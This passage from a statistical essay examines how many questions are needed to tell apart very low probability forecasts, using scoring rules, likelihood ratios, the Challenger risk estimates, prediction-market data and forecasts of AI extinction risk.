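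Coelho proves that, for some pairs of forecasts, every test needs a number of rounds that grows in proportion to one over the tail probability. Comparing intervals with a 1% miss rate therefore takes about ten times as many rounds as comparing intervals with a 10% miss rate, and the number of misses needed does not shrink as misses become rarer. Coelho also proves that some method achieves this rate, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, if the two forecasts stay within a fixed distance of each other and their miss rates stay close to the intended level.

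His simulations show the same pattern. He compared a correct interval with one that was slightly too narrow, and varied the intended miss rate from 20% down to 0.5%. The number of rounds needed to expose the narrow interval grew roughly in proportion to one over the miss rate, but the median number of misses stayed between 191 and 237. For an interval that was slightly too wide, the median stayed between 126 and 181. At the 0.5% level, a cruder method, which allows for the largest possible swing in the scores instead of estimating their actual variation, needed 50 to 73 times as many rounds. Replacing p(1 − p) with 1/4 when events are rare inflates the required sample in the same way.

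Real data were less generous. Coelho compared six forecasting methods on seven data sets, which included electricity prices, road traffic and an exchange rate. His method could tell apart 70% of the pairs when they issued 80% intervals, but only 18% when they issued 99% intervals. The methods did not become more alike at the higher level. There were simply few misses to go on: the median pair had 179 in more than ten thousand rounds. (He also finds that a standard significance test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster when misses are scarce.)

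The argument carries over to yes-or-no questions, though it isn't directly about them. A question on which the event doesn't happen corresponds to a day on which the price stays inside both intervals. The proof that no test can do better also carries over, because Coelho proves it with an outcome that can take only two values, which amounts to telling apart two coins with slightly different biases. Applied to yes-or-no questions, the proof gives a bound that holds for any scoring rule. Suppose the true probability of each event is either p or p(1 + r), and we want at most a 5% chance of error in either case. If p is small, we need enough questions to expect at least 1.6/r² events when the probability is p. Detecting a 10% difference therefore takes at least 160 expected events, whether p is one in a hundred or one in a million.

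### One per cent against one in a million

The disagreement between A and B is far larger than 10%, and large disagreements take much less evidence to settle. The likelihood ratio measures that evidence. It is the probability of the observed outcomes under one forecaster's numbers divided by their probability under the other's. Its logarithm is the difference between the two forecasters' total log scores.

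Suppose A and B answer the same independent questions. Each time an event doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is about 1.01 in B's favour, because A gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and B gave it 0.999999. These ratios multiply, so after 299 questions without an event the combined ratio is about 20 to 1 for B. Someone who had thought A twenty times as likely as B to be right would now think them about equally likely.

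If A is right, however, the chance of seeing no event in 299 questions is 0.99 to the power 299, or about 5%, so there is a 95% chance of at least one. A's forecasts make an event on any one question 10,000 times as probable as B's do. If exactly one event happens, the other 298 questions divide that factor by about 20, which leaves odds of 500 to 1 in favour of A. If B is right, the chance of any event among the 299 questions is only 0.03%. With these two forecasts, therefore, 299 questions are very likely to give strong evidence for whichever forecaster is right.

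Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, 3/n is roughly the highest probability per trial that remains plausible at the 95% level. The number is three because the chance of seeing no rare events when we expect three is about 5%.

Calculating from the average evidence per question understates the number of questions needed. If A is right, the expected gap in log score is 0.082 per question, so 37 questions give evidence of 20 to 1 for A on average. But there is a 69% chance that no event happens in those 37 questions, and the evidence then points slightly towards B.

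Separating A from B takes 300 questions, far fewer than the about 1,080 questions with probabilities below 1% that it took to separate F from G. A and B are easier to separate because they disagree by a factor of 10,000 on every question, whereas F and G disagree by less than a factor of two on half of those 1,080.

### Smaller disagreements and smaller probabilities

The table below applies the same calculation to other pairs of forecasts. Two of the pairs are the XPT medians for extinction caused by AI, by 2100 (3% and 0.38%) and by 2030 (0.02% and one in a million). The results for each pair are for a hypothetical set of many independent questions on which two forecasters differ by that much.

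| Forecasts | Questions without an event that give 20 to 1 for the lower forecast | Chance of at least one event in that many questions if the higher forecast is right | Likelihood ratio if exactly one event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 0.38% | 113 | 97% | 2.5 to 1 for the lower |
| 1% and one in a million | 299 | 95% | 500 to 1 for the higher |
| 0.02% and one in a million | about 15,000 | 95% | 10 to 1 for the higher |
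| One in 10,000 and one in a million | about 30,300 | 95% | 5 to 1 for the higher |

The forecasts in the first pair are only a factor of eight apart, so, unlike in the other pairs, a single event in 113 questions still leaves the evidence favoring the lower one. On average, it takes about 83 questions to reach 20 to 1 if 3% is right and about 160 if 0.38% is right. These averages are again optimistic, because with 83 questions a forecaster who is right to say 3% has only a 46% chance of reaching 20 to 1.

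Fixing a threshold in advance gives a more dependable figure. With 208 questions, suppose we side with the higher forecast if three or more events happen and with the lower forecast otherwise. The chance of choosing wrongly is then just under 5% whichever forecast is right. So about two hundred independent questions would be enough to settle a disagreement as large as the one in the XPT about 2100, if the same two groups disagreed by that much on each question.

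To get a general rule from the same approach, we treat the number of events as a Poisson variable and find, for each size of disagreement, the smallest expected number of events that keeps both chances of error at or below 5%.

| How many times higher one forecast is | Events to expect if the higher forecast is right | Questions if the higher forecast is 1% | Questions if it is one in 10,000 | Questions if it is one in a million |
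|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 3,100 | 310,000 | 31 million |
| 3 | 16 | 1,600 | 160,000 | 16 million |
| 8 | 6.3 | 630 | 63,000 | 6.3 million |
| 60 or more | 3 | 300 | 30,000 | 3 million |

The number of events we need to tell two forecasts apart depends on how much they disagree, and the number of questions needed to get those events depends on the higher of the two probabilities. Once the probabilities differ by a factor of about 60, a larger disagreement no longer reduces the number of events we need. If we expected only one or two events, there may well have been none, and then we can't rule out even a forecaster who said the event was impossible.

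A few hundred comparable questions can settle a large disagreement when one side gives a probability of 1% or more. When both sides give very low probabilities, reaching the same confidence takes tens of thousands of questions, or millions. This is a problem for the XPT's forecasts for 2030, where the two medians were far apart but even the higher one was only 0.02%.

Real forecasters give different probabilities to different questions, so the simplest method is to add up the higher forecaster's probabilities. Once the total reaches three, those probabilities imply at least a 95% chance that one or more of the events has happened. Three hundred forecasts of 1% add up to three, as do 100 forecasts of 1% plus 100 of 2%.

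Existing records of AI forecasts are far too short to distinguish a probability of 1% from one in a million. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* covers 64 resolved yes-or-no questions. A forecaster who put 1% on every one of them would expect 0.64 events on average, with a 47% chance of at least one. If none happened, the likelihood ratio would favour one in a million over 1% by only 1.9 to 1. The 64 questions drew 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, but the extra forecasts don't help because they all concern the same 64 outcomes.

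### How often forecasts of 1% come true

Another way to check very low forecasts is to collect many of them and test their calibration. The table above shows that it takes about 3,100 independent questions to tell whether events forecast at 1% happen 1% of the time or only 0.5%.

The early evidence from Metaculus falls well short of that. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) found good calibration at low probabilities, but it drew on only 48 questions and its lowest group covered forecasts from 1% to 5%. A reply to the forum question *Is there any information on how well-calibrated the community predictions are on Metaculus?* used 71 resolved questions. It found that events given less than about a 20% chance happened more often than predicted, and it described predictions of 1% as "obviously overconfident". But even if all 71 questions had received forecasts of 1%, calibrated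 forecasters would expect only 0.7 events, so one or two surprises could have produced that result.

Superforecasters have a much longer record. Good Judgment Inc's *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) uses six years of data to compare their accuracy with that of a large group of online forecasters. But an advantage in overall accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy on forecasts of 1% or less, because G could have that advantage too.

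Prediction markets provide far more data. A contract on these markets pays one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents amounts to a forecast of 5%. Bets on unlikely outcomes have long tended to give worse returns than bets on likely ones, which suggests that betting prices usually overstate small probabilities. Economists call this pattern the favourite-longshot bias.

Whether this is true of Polymarket depends on whether each market or each contract gets equal weight. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades there and found purchases below 10 cents in 576,084 resolved markets. These cheap contracts paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied when markets were weighted equally, but 0.23 points less often when contracts were (95% interval from −0.55 to +0.09).

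Buyers of cheap contracts still lost 6.3% on average when each market counted equally. This can happen because a pricing error of a given size is a larger percentage of a lower price, and it suggests that the cheapest contracts were overpriced even though cheap contracts as a whole were not. Even a very large number of trades can leave the average return uncertain. Purchases below 10 cents occurred in 298,445 sports markets, but the pooled return on them has a 95% interval from −75% to +111%, probably because a few winning long shots with a lot of money on them dominated the total.

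On Kalshi, a US prediction market, the bias is clearer. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected 313,972 contract prices, of which 106,209 were between 1 and 10 cents. Buyers at those prices lost more than 60% of their money on average, after fees. There are fewer independent observations than prices, because the data include both sides of every trade and up to 11 daily prices for the same contract. The prices come from 12,403 separate events, and Bürgi and colleagues allow for this dependence in their statistical tests.

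In *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, Jon Becker analysed 72.1 million Kalshi trades from 2021 to 2025. People who bought "yes" at 1 cent lost 41%, which implies that those events happened about 0.59% of the time. People who bought "no" at 1 cent, betting against events priced as almost certain, gained 23%, which implies that they won about 1.23% of the time. A price of 1 cent was therefore too high for "yes" and too low for "no". Becker attributes the traders' losses to a preference for betting on "yes".

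The figure of 0.59% is some evidence that markets overstate rare events, but Kalshi's minimum price would have made its market overstate the rarest events even if every trader had judged them perfectly. Bürgi and colleagues explain that prices ran from 1 to 99 cents in whole cents. Traders who thought an event had a chance of one in a thousand, or one in a million, could not buy "yes" for less than 1 cent. The market's forecasts, like G's, therefore never went below 1%.

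## How a record without disasters favours the lower forecast

Each time an event fails to happen, the forecaster who gave it the lower probability gains a little over the other. When forecaster A gives 1% and forecaster B gives one in a million, a single event cancels about 900 of B's gains on the log score and about 200 on the Brier score.

Until the first event occurs, B leads under either rule, even if A is right. If every event really has a probability of 1%, as A forecast, B is still more likely than not to be ahead after 68 questions and has a 37% chance of being ahead after 100. As long as no event has occurred, a strictly proper rule ranks forecasters by how low their forecasts were, so someone who forecast zero every time comes first.

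### The Space Shuttle before and after Challenger

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

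Challenger's last flight followed 24 successful Shuttle flights, according to an audit by the National Research Council. Each success was 0.99999/0.99, or about 1.01, times as probable on the managers' figure as on the engineers', so the 24 together favoured the managers' figure by a likelihood ratio of 1.27 to 1. Feynman compared NASA's reliance on past success to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Surviving one pull of the trigger favours an empty revolver over one with a single bullet in six chambers by 1.2 to 1, which is nearly as strong as the evidence from the 24 flights.

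The loss of Challenger was 1,000 times as probable on the engineers' figure as on management's, so after the 25th flight the ratio was about 800 to 1 in the engineers' favour. NASA's *The Space Shuttle* lists 135 missions by the end of the programme in 2011. Two of them, Challenger's and Columbia's, ended in disaster, which brings the ratio to about 260,000 to 1.

The Shuttle could not have flown often enough to prove the managers right. If all 135 missions had returned safely, the record would have favoured their figure by less than 4 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would have taken about 300 safe flights. Feynman wrote that if the risk really were 1 in 100,000, tests would yield "nothing but a string of perfect flights", which could put an upper limit on the risk but not measure it.

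Other estimates of the same risk show how much a single event can change a ranking. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, mention one early analysis that put the risk at 1 in 35 and another that put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. They also report that NASA's Teri Hamlin estimated in hindsight that the risk was 1 in 12 on the first flight and about 1 in 10 soon afterwards. The table gives the total log penalty each figure would have received as the forecast for every flight.

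| Risk per flight | Log penalty after 24 safe flights | Log penalty after the loss on the 25th |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.0002 | 11.51 |
| 1 in 1,000 (top of one early analysis) | 0.02 | 6.93 |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 0.24 | 4.85 |
| 1 in 35 (another early analysis) | 0.70 | 4.25 |
| 1 in 10 (hindsight) | 2.53 | 4.83 |

After 24 safe flights, the estimates rank in order of size, with the lowest first. After the loss on the 25th, 1 in 35 ranks first and the managers' estimate ranks last. The estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 are almost level, because the 24 safe flights favoured the lower one by about 10 to 1 and the loss favoured the higher one by the same ratio. The record was enough to discredit the managers' figure, but not to show whether the engineers' 1 in 100 was right or too low by a factor of ten.

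The hindsight estimates suggest that they were too optimistic. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used a risk model that drew on 30 years of flights, and found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 8%, so NASA would have been lucky, and its record would have made the Shuttle look safer than it was. People who already know which parts failed may exaggerate how likely the failures were. But Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted at the time.

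The risk also changed over time, although a single figure per flight implies that it was constant. By the same hindsight estimates, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. Later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80%. The ratio of 260,000 to 1 therefore compares two fixed forecasts, neither of which was right for the whole programme.

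Feynman had better evidence than the 24 flights. Solid-fuel rockets like the Shuttle's boosters had flown nearly 2,900 times and failed 121 times, or about once in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that slightly better than 1 in 100 was possible with special care. These rates were for a single rocket, and each Shuttle carried two. NASA officials objected that those rockets had flown without crews. But earlier Shuttle flights had also given warning of danger. Hot gas had eroded the booster seals, which engineers had not designed to erode, and officials took the safe return of those flights as a reason to fly again. Scoring forecasts only on whether the vehicle was lost repeats this mistake, because each safe return with damaged seals counts in favour of the managers' forecast.

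A period without a catastrophe will do as little to settle the disagreement over AI. If no AI catastrophe occurs by 2030, the likelihood ratio favouring the XPT superforecasters' 0.01% over the AI experts' 0.35% will be only 1.003 to 1.

### Do scoring rules punish underestimates more?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that measures of forecasting skill are insensitive to overestimates of tail risks but "extremely sensitive" to underestimates. They support the second claim by citing the log score's infinite penalty, and say that Metaculus adopted the log score for this reason.

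However, that penalty applies only to a forecast of exactly zero. At Metaculus' minimum of 0.1%, the worst possible log penalty is 6.9, compared with 4.6 for a forecast of 1%.

Whether underestimates are penalised more on average depends on which errors we regard as equally large. Narayanan and Kapoor talk about orders of magnitude, so suppose that an event has a true probability of 0.1%, and that one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.01%. Each is wrong by a factor of ten. The overestimate raises the expected log penalty by 0.0067, almost five times the 0.0014 added by the underestimate. On the Brier score, the expected increase is 100 times as large for the overestimate. An underestimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 2,300 to raise the expected log penalty as much as the tenfold overestimate does.

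If we measure errors in percentage points instead, the Brier score penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, because its expected gap is the squared error. The log score penalises underestimates more. If the truth is 1%, its expected gap is about five times as large for a forecast of 0.1% as for a forecast of 1.9%.

A third comparison holds the two forecasts fixed and takes each in turn as the truth. It suits the dispute between A and B best, and it gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because the log score would penalise B's mistake about eight times as heavily as A's. The Brier score, however, would penalise both mistakes equally.

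An error with a larger expected penalty can still take longer to show up in a forecaster's record. Someone who overestimates rare risks gets a small penalty on nearly every question, while someone who underestimates them gets no penalty for a long time and then a large one all at once. The essay *Can you cheat the Brier score?* makes this point about forecasters who treat events with a 99% chance as certain. It takes quite a few predictions to prove them wrong, and until then their overconfidence improves their scores.

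The thought experiment with F and G supports the same conclusion. When they answer the same questions, it takes twice as many questions on the log score to expose F's very low probabilities if G is right as it does to expose G's floor if F is right. On the Brier score, it takes four times as many. Underestimates therefore take longer to expose than overestimates, even though they are penalised so heavily when the event happens. A good overall record can conceal exaggerated tail risks, as Narayanan and Kapoor rightly argue, but it can conceal understated ones at least as well.

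They leave underestimates out of scope, arguing that people with high estimates bear the burden of proof because people cite high estimates, not low ones, to justify policies that restrict freedom. This argument is about who must justify their numbers, and it would hold just as well if scoring rules penalised overestimates and underestimates alike.

### A significance test that prefers the less cautious forecaster

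A quiet record can mislead even when one forecaster's lead is statistically significant. The usual test for significance is the Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It averages the differences between two forecasters' scores on each question and divides that average by its standard error, which it estimates from how much the differences vary within the record. If the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the lead is significant at the 5% level. If the forecasters are equally good, each should come out significantly ahead only 2.5% of the time.

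The test relies on the average difference being roughly normally distributed, which requires a reasonable number of events. If no event has happened after 100 questions, B has gained the same 0.01 over A on every question. The differences don't vary, so the estimated standard error is zero and B's lead looks overwhelming on the test. (If the forecasts varied slightly between questions, the standard error would be small instead of zero, and the result would be the same.) Yet the likelihood ratio favours B by only 2.7 to 1.

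If one event has happened, the likelihood ratio is about 3,700 to 1 in favour of A. But that event also makes the score differences vary so much that A's lead is less than one standard error, which is not statistically significant. A's lead becomes significant only with four or more events in the hundred questions. If the true probability is 1%, there is about a 2% chance of that many events and a 37% chance of none, in which case the test favours B. The test is then some 20 times as likely to favour B as A, even though A's forecast is correct and B's is too low by a factor of 10,000.

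Coelho proves a similar result for prediction intervals, where misses correspond to events and the forecaster with the narrower interval is the less cautious one. In a long enough record, the probability that the test finds this forecaster significantly better is at least the probability of seeing no misses, whichever forecaster is actually better. Coelho also shows that no test with properly controlled errors can favour the narrower interval this often when few misses are likely, so the extra findings in its favour are mistakes and do not reflect greater statistical power.

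His simulations show that the problem persists even after a few misses. He constructed pairs of forecasters with equal expected scores and compared their 99% intervals over 250 rounds. The test should have favoured the narrower interval in 2.5% of samples, but it did so in 12.0% when outcomes followed a normal distribution and in 18.6% when extreme outcomes were more common. It did not favour the wider interval in more than 2.8% of samples in any of his designs. With fewer than 25 expected misses, it always favoured the narrower interval more than twice as often as it should have.

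Stock market data show a weaker version of the same pattern. Coelho compared every pair of six standard models for forecasting daily losses on seven stock indices, using windows of 250 trading days. For losses beyond the 97.5% level, 73% of the significant results favoured the less conservative model. He then checked each significant result against the ranking of the two models on all the other days. Of the results that favoured the less conservative model, 18.4% disagreed with that ranking, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more conservative one. At the 99% level, the figures were 21.1% and 10.5%.

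Most of the significant results therefore pointed the right way, even those that favoured the less conservative model. The windows overlap in time across indices and share the same market shocks, so the gap is quite uncertain. Coelho's 95% interval for it runs from 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points at the 97.5% level, and from zero to 18.9 at the 99% level. Over the full period, 67% of the significant comparisons also favoured the less conservative model, so at the 97.5% level the short windows added only a modest tilt.

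Two standard corrections for small samples made almost no difference in Coelho's simulations. They adjust the estimate of the variance, but the error comes from lopsided differences, with many small gains for the less cautious forecaster and a few large losses. Coelho had more success with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed record to estimate how the test statistic behaves. This kept the error in favour of the narrower interval at or below 3.6% in every case but one, where only four misses were likely and the error was 6.4%. But a bootstrap can only redraw what the record contains, so if there has been no event, every new sample will also be free of events and the lower forecast will score better in all of them.

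### What an unsure forecaster should report

People who forecast 1% rarely believe the probability is exactly 1%, and may think it could be much higher or lower. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, because scoring rules penalize underestimates more than overestimates, it is rational for such forecasters to report the higher end of their range. They suggest this as one reason published estimates of AI risk may be inflated.

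The best report is in fact the mean of the range, weighted by how plausible the forecaster finds each value. Call this mean m. The forecaster expects the event to happen with probability m, so the expected log penalty for reporting q is

−m ln q − (1 − m) ln(1 − q).

The formula depends on the range only through m. Its slope is zero when m/q = (1 − m)/(1 − q), which is true only at q = m. The Brier score, like any strictly proper rule, has the same optimum.

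Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be one in a million or 2%. The mean is 1.00005%, so the best report is about 1%. Compared with that report, 2% would add 0.003 to the expected log penalty, and one in a million would add 0.082. A forecaster who had to choose between those two values should therefore choose 2%, but forecasters are free to report the mean instead. Under the Brier score, the two values have the same expected penalty because they are equally far from the mean.

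Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that the incentive is to report the mean. They still object that what we intuitively call someone's "true belief" may be closer to the median, the value that the person thinks the true probability is equally likely to be above or below. If our forecaster gives a weight of 60% to a probability of one in a million and 40% to a probability of 2%, the median is one in a million and the mean is 0.8%, which is 8,000 times higher.

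Smoother ranges have the same property. A forecaster might have a median of 1 in 10,000 and think there is about a two-thirds chance that this is right to within a factor of ten either way. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 0.14%, which is 14 times the median and higher than about 87% of the distribution. For beliefs like these, the mean lies towards the higher end, so the advice is roughly right. This is due to the shape of the beliefs, and would still be true if the scoring rule punished errors in both directions equally.

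To reward the median instead, we would need to observe the true probability. We observe only whether the event happens, and if a rule scores a report using only that outcome, the report's expected score depends on the forecaster's range of probabilities only through its mean. Two people with the same mean therefore have the same best report under any such rule, even if their medians are very different.

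It seems wrong to call the mean a biased report, because it is the probability at which the forecaster should be willing to bet. With the 60-40 beliefs above, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens has a 60% chance of being worth a hundredth of a cent and a 40% chance of being worth $2, so a fair price is 80 cents. A forecaster who went by the median would sell it for a hundredth of a cent and expect to lose almost 80 cents.

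Someone who looked at such a forecaster's individual numbers might still suspect exaggeration. Over many independent questions of this kind, 60% of the forecasts would be too high by a factor of 8,000 and 40% would be too low by a factor of 2.5. Yet 0.8% of the events would happen, as forecast. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated even if most of their estimates of rare risks are far too high.

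The drawback of the mean is that it depends almost entirely on the weight given to the high values. Replacing one in a million with one in a billion in the even split would change the forecast by one part in 20,000, but cutting the weight on 2% from a half to a twentieth would lower it from 1% to 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that everyone who forecasts existential risk from AI has little evidence for that weight. If so, the weight is a guess, and the mean is no more reliable than that guess. Forecasters may not respond to the incentive at all when the outcome is decades away.

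When there is a record, the weight given to each forecast should change with it. Someone who gave equal weight to the engineers' and the managers' figures before the first Shuttle flight would have put the risk at 0.5% per flight. After 24 safe flights, they should have lowered it to 0.44%, and after Challenger was lost on the 25th, raised it to almost exactly 1%.

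## What a different scoring rule can and cannot change

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write of forecasters who inflate tail risks that "No scoring rule adequately penalizes this type of miscalibration." A rule with a larger penalty is easy to write, but it would not fix the problem because it does not help us find out who is right.

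On the log score, the expected penalty for a tenfold overestimate shrinks in proportion to the probability of the event. A different rule can keep that penalty constant. Suppose a forecaster who reports q gets a penalty of ln q if the event does not happen and ln q + 1/q if it does. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is ln q + p/q, which is smallest at q = p, so the rule is strictly proper. Under this rule, a tenfold overestimate adds ln 10 + 0.1 − 1, or about 1.4, to the expected penalty, whether the true probability is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

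Under this rule, forecaster B, who says one in a million, leads forecaster A, who says 1%, by about 2,750 points after 299 questions without an event, compared with 3 on the log score. But the likelihood ratio is still 20 to 1, and the chance of seeing no events if A is right is still 5%. The new rule makes the comparison between F, who knows every true probability, and G, who never goes below 1%, worse. F's expected lead rises to 0.005 per question, but when an event happens to which F gave probability p, F falls behind by roughly 1/p. These losses are so large that the variance of the difference in their scores is infinite.

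### The most powerful test

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, the 1933 result mentioned earlier, shows why no scoring rule can avoid this. Suppose exactly one of two fully specified forecasts, A and B, is right, and we want a test that wrongly sides with A at most 5% of the time when B is right. Such a test amounts to a list of possible records for which we would side with A. Each record we add to the list raises the chance of wrongly siding with A by the record's probability under B, and raises the chance of correctly siding with A by its probability under A. We therefore do best to add the records with the highest ratio of A's probability to B's until their total probability under B reaches 5%. That ratio is the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the difference between the two forecasts' total log scores.

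If A gives every question one probability and B gives every question another, only the number of events matters, so any strictly proper rule can match this test with a suitable threshold. When forecasts vary between questions, the log score weights each event as the lemma requires, but other rules generally do not.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a paired comparison needs fewer questions to expose G on the Brier score (81,000) than on the log score (108,000). That calculation covered only how often F would be ahead if F was right, while the lemma also covers how often F would be ahead if G was right. The chances below are for 81,000 shared questions, using a Poisson count of events instead of the normal approximation.

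| | F chosen if F is right | F chosen if G is right |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, F chosen if ahead | 93% | 21% |
| Log score, F chosen if ahead | 91% | 15% |
| Log score, F chosen even if up to 0.7 points behind | 95% | 21% |

The Brier score puts F ahead more often in both cases. But if we accept the same 21% risk of error with the log score, we identify F slightly more often than with the Brier score.

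Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) tested this by simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They drew data from a normal distribution and compared two forecasts, that same distribution and one with heavier tails. A significance test based on the ordinary log score came close to the limit on power set by the lemma. When they looked only at the far tail, it was much more powerful than tests based on scores designed to emphasise that region.

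The lemma assumes that one of the two forecasts is exactly right, which is rarely true of real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues also ran simulations in which both forecasts were wrong. In one of these, a rule related to the Brier score identified the better forecast more often than the log score did.

### When both forecasters are wrong

When neither forecaster reports the true probability, proper scoring rules can rank the two differently, as they did earlier for forecasts of 3% and 0.38%. This can also happen with A and B.

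Suppose the true rate is 0.2%. Then A's forecast of 1% is five times too high, and B's forecast of one in a million is 2,000 times too low. We would expect two events in 1,000 questions.

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A's gain over B from 2 events | 2 × 9.21 = 18.4 | 2 × 0.0199 = 0.040 |
| B's gain over A from 998 non-events | 998 × 0.01005 = 10.0 | 998 × 0.0001 = 0.100 |
| Result | A leads by 8.4 | B leads by 0.060 |

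The expected score gaps give the same result. On the Brier score, A's gap from the truth is (0.01 − 0.002)², or 0.000064, and B's is 0.000004, so B does better. On the log score, A's gap is 0.0048 and B's is 0.0132, so A does better. More data will not resolve this disagreement, which arises whenever the true rate is between the rules' break-even rates of one in 917 and one in 200.

*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* points out that a forecast of zero beats any forecast above twice the true rate on the Brier score. If the true rate is 0.2%, someone who calls the event impossible outscores someone who says 0.5%. At that same rate, A's 1% loses on the log score to forecasts between about 0.007% and 1%, but beats any forecast below that range.

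MacKay gives a general way to compare rules. For a small error, the expected penalty is about half the squared error multiplied by a weight that depends on the true probability. The table lists this weight for three rules, including the spherical score, a less common proper rule that is most sensitive near 50%.

| True probability | Brier score | Log score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
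| 1% | 2 | 101 | 1.03 |
| One in a million | 2 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 |

Only the ratios within a column are meaningful, since multiplying a score by a constant doesn't change any rankings. The Brier score penalizes an error of a tenth of a percentage point equally at every probability, while the log score penalizes it about 25 times as much at 1% as at 50%.

The choice of rule should therefore depend on what people will do with the forecasts. Serafini and colleagues suggest the log score for uses such as a public alarm, where a forecaster who is too confident that nothing will happen may contribute to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. Many people would also favour the log score for AI catastrophe, but that depends on a judgement about which mistakes are worse, and we can't make that judgement from forecasters' records.

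Rankings of AI forecasters already depend on the choice of scoring rule. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models to forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury in simulated strategy games. On yes-or-no questions, scored with the Brier score, more capable models did better at the longest forecast horizon (a rank correlation of +0.45 across 27 models). More capable models did worse when they had to give a whole range of possible values (−0.42 across 28 models). These forecasts were scored with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for whether the outcome will exceed each possible level.

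The difference came mainly from the upper tail. More capable models recognised rapid growth and raised their high-end estimates, which turned out far too high when growth stopped. That error barely affects the score on a single question about whether the treasury will exceed its present level. Merrill and colleagues also calculated Brier scores from the same ranges to rule out question format as the cause, and the correlation again changed sign.

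### Rare events in a mixed average

A scoring rule can be sensitive to rare events, yet that sensitivity can have little effect on the overall average. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give an example with 100 questions, 50 about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster foresees the outcome of every rare question but says 50% on the others. Another says 5% on every rare question but has modest skill on the others, which lowers the Brier score there from 0.25 to 0.15.

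The first forecaster averages 0.125 and the second about 0.099, so the second scores better. Someone who always forecasts the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.0475 for a 5% event and 0.0099 for a 1% event. Even perfect foresight can improve on that score by at most those amounts per question.

Switching to the log score helps but does not reverse this result. Suppose the second forecaster reaches 0.15 by giving calibrated forecasts of 18% and 82%. The average log penalties are then about 0.347 for the forecaster with perfect foresight and 0.338 for the other. As with F and G, the remedy is to score the rare questions separately.

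Checking calibration alone would be worse. Paleka and colleagues imagine forecasting whether each of 100 cardinals will become pope. Someone who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others is less well calibrated but much more useful. The second forecaster does better on both proper scores, with a total log penalty of 3.2 instead of 5.6 and a total Brier score of 0.85 instead of 0.99.

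### Scoring only the disasters

If we judge forecasters only on the disasters that happened, because rare disasters are what we care about, the best score goes to whoever always predicts disaster, since the best possible forecast on those questions is 100%. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

In their main simulation, one forecaster knows as much as anyone could about each outcome, and an "extremist" shifts the same forecast upwards by two and a half standard deviations of the outcome. Over all 10,000 outcomes, the average log penalty is 1.22 for the first forecaster and 5.90 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, it is 2.30 for the first forecaster and 1.88 for the extremist. This reversal occurs only when outcomes are fairly hard to predict, because a first forecaster who can predict them closely also scores better on the extreme cases.

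The same thing happened with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. One model scored best on every measure over the whole period, but on none when they counted only the quarters with very low growth or very high inflation, about a tenth of the total. In those quarters, all four models also seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than inflation in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

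Giving disasters extra weight, instead of discarding everything else, causes a milder version of the problem. If we multiply the score by w whenever the event happens, a forecaster who believes p should report

wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With a weight of 100, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting about 50%. This is true of both the log score and the Brier score, so the weighting makes either rule improper.

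Public reputations often rest on this kind of scoring. Lerch and colleagues cite the praise for economists who predicted the 2008 financial crisis. They also cite Denrell and Fang's study of economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal*, which found that those who were better at predicting extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. A forecaster who correctly predicted one AI disaster would deserve credit, but we would also need to know how many other disasters that person had predicted.

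### Proper rules for rare and extreme events

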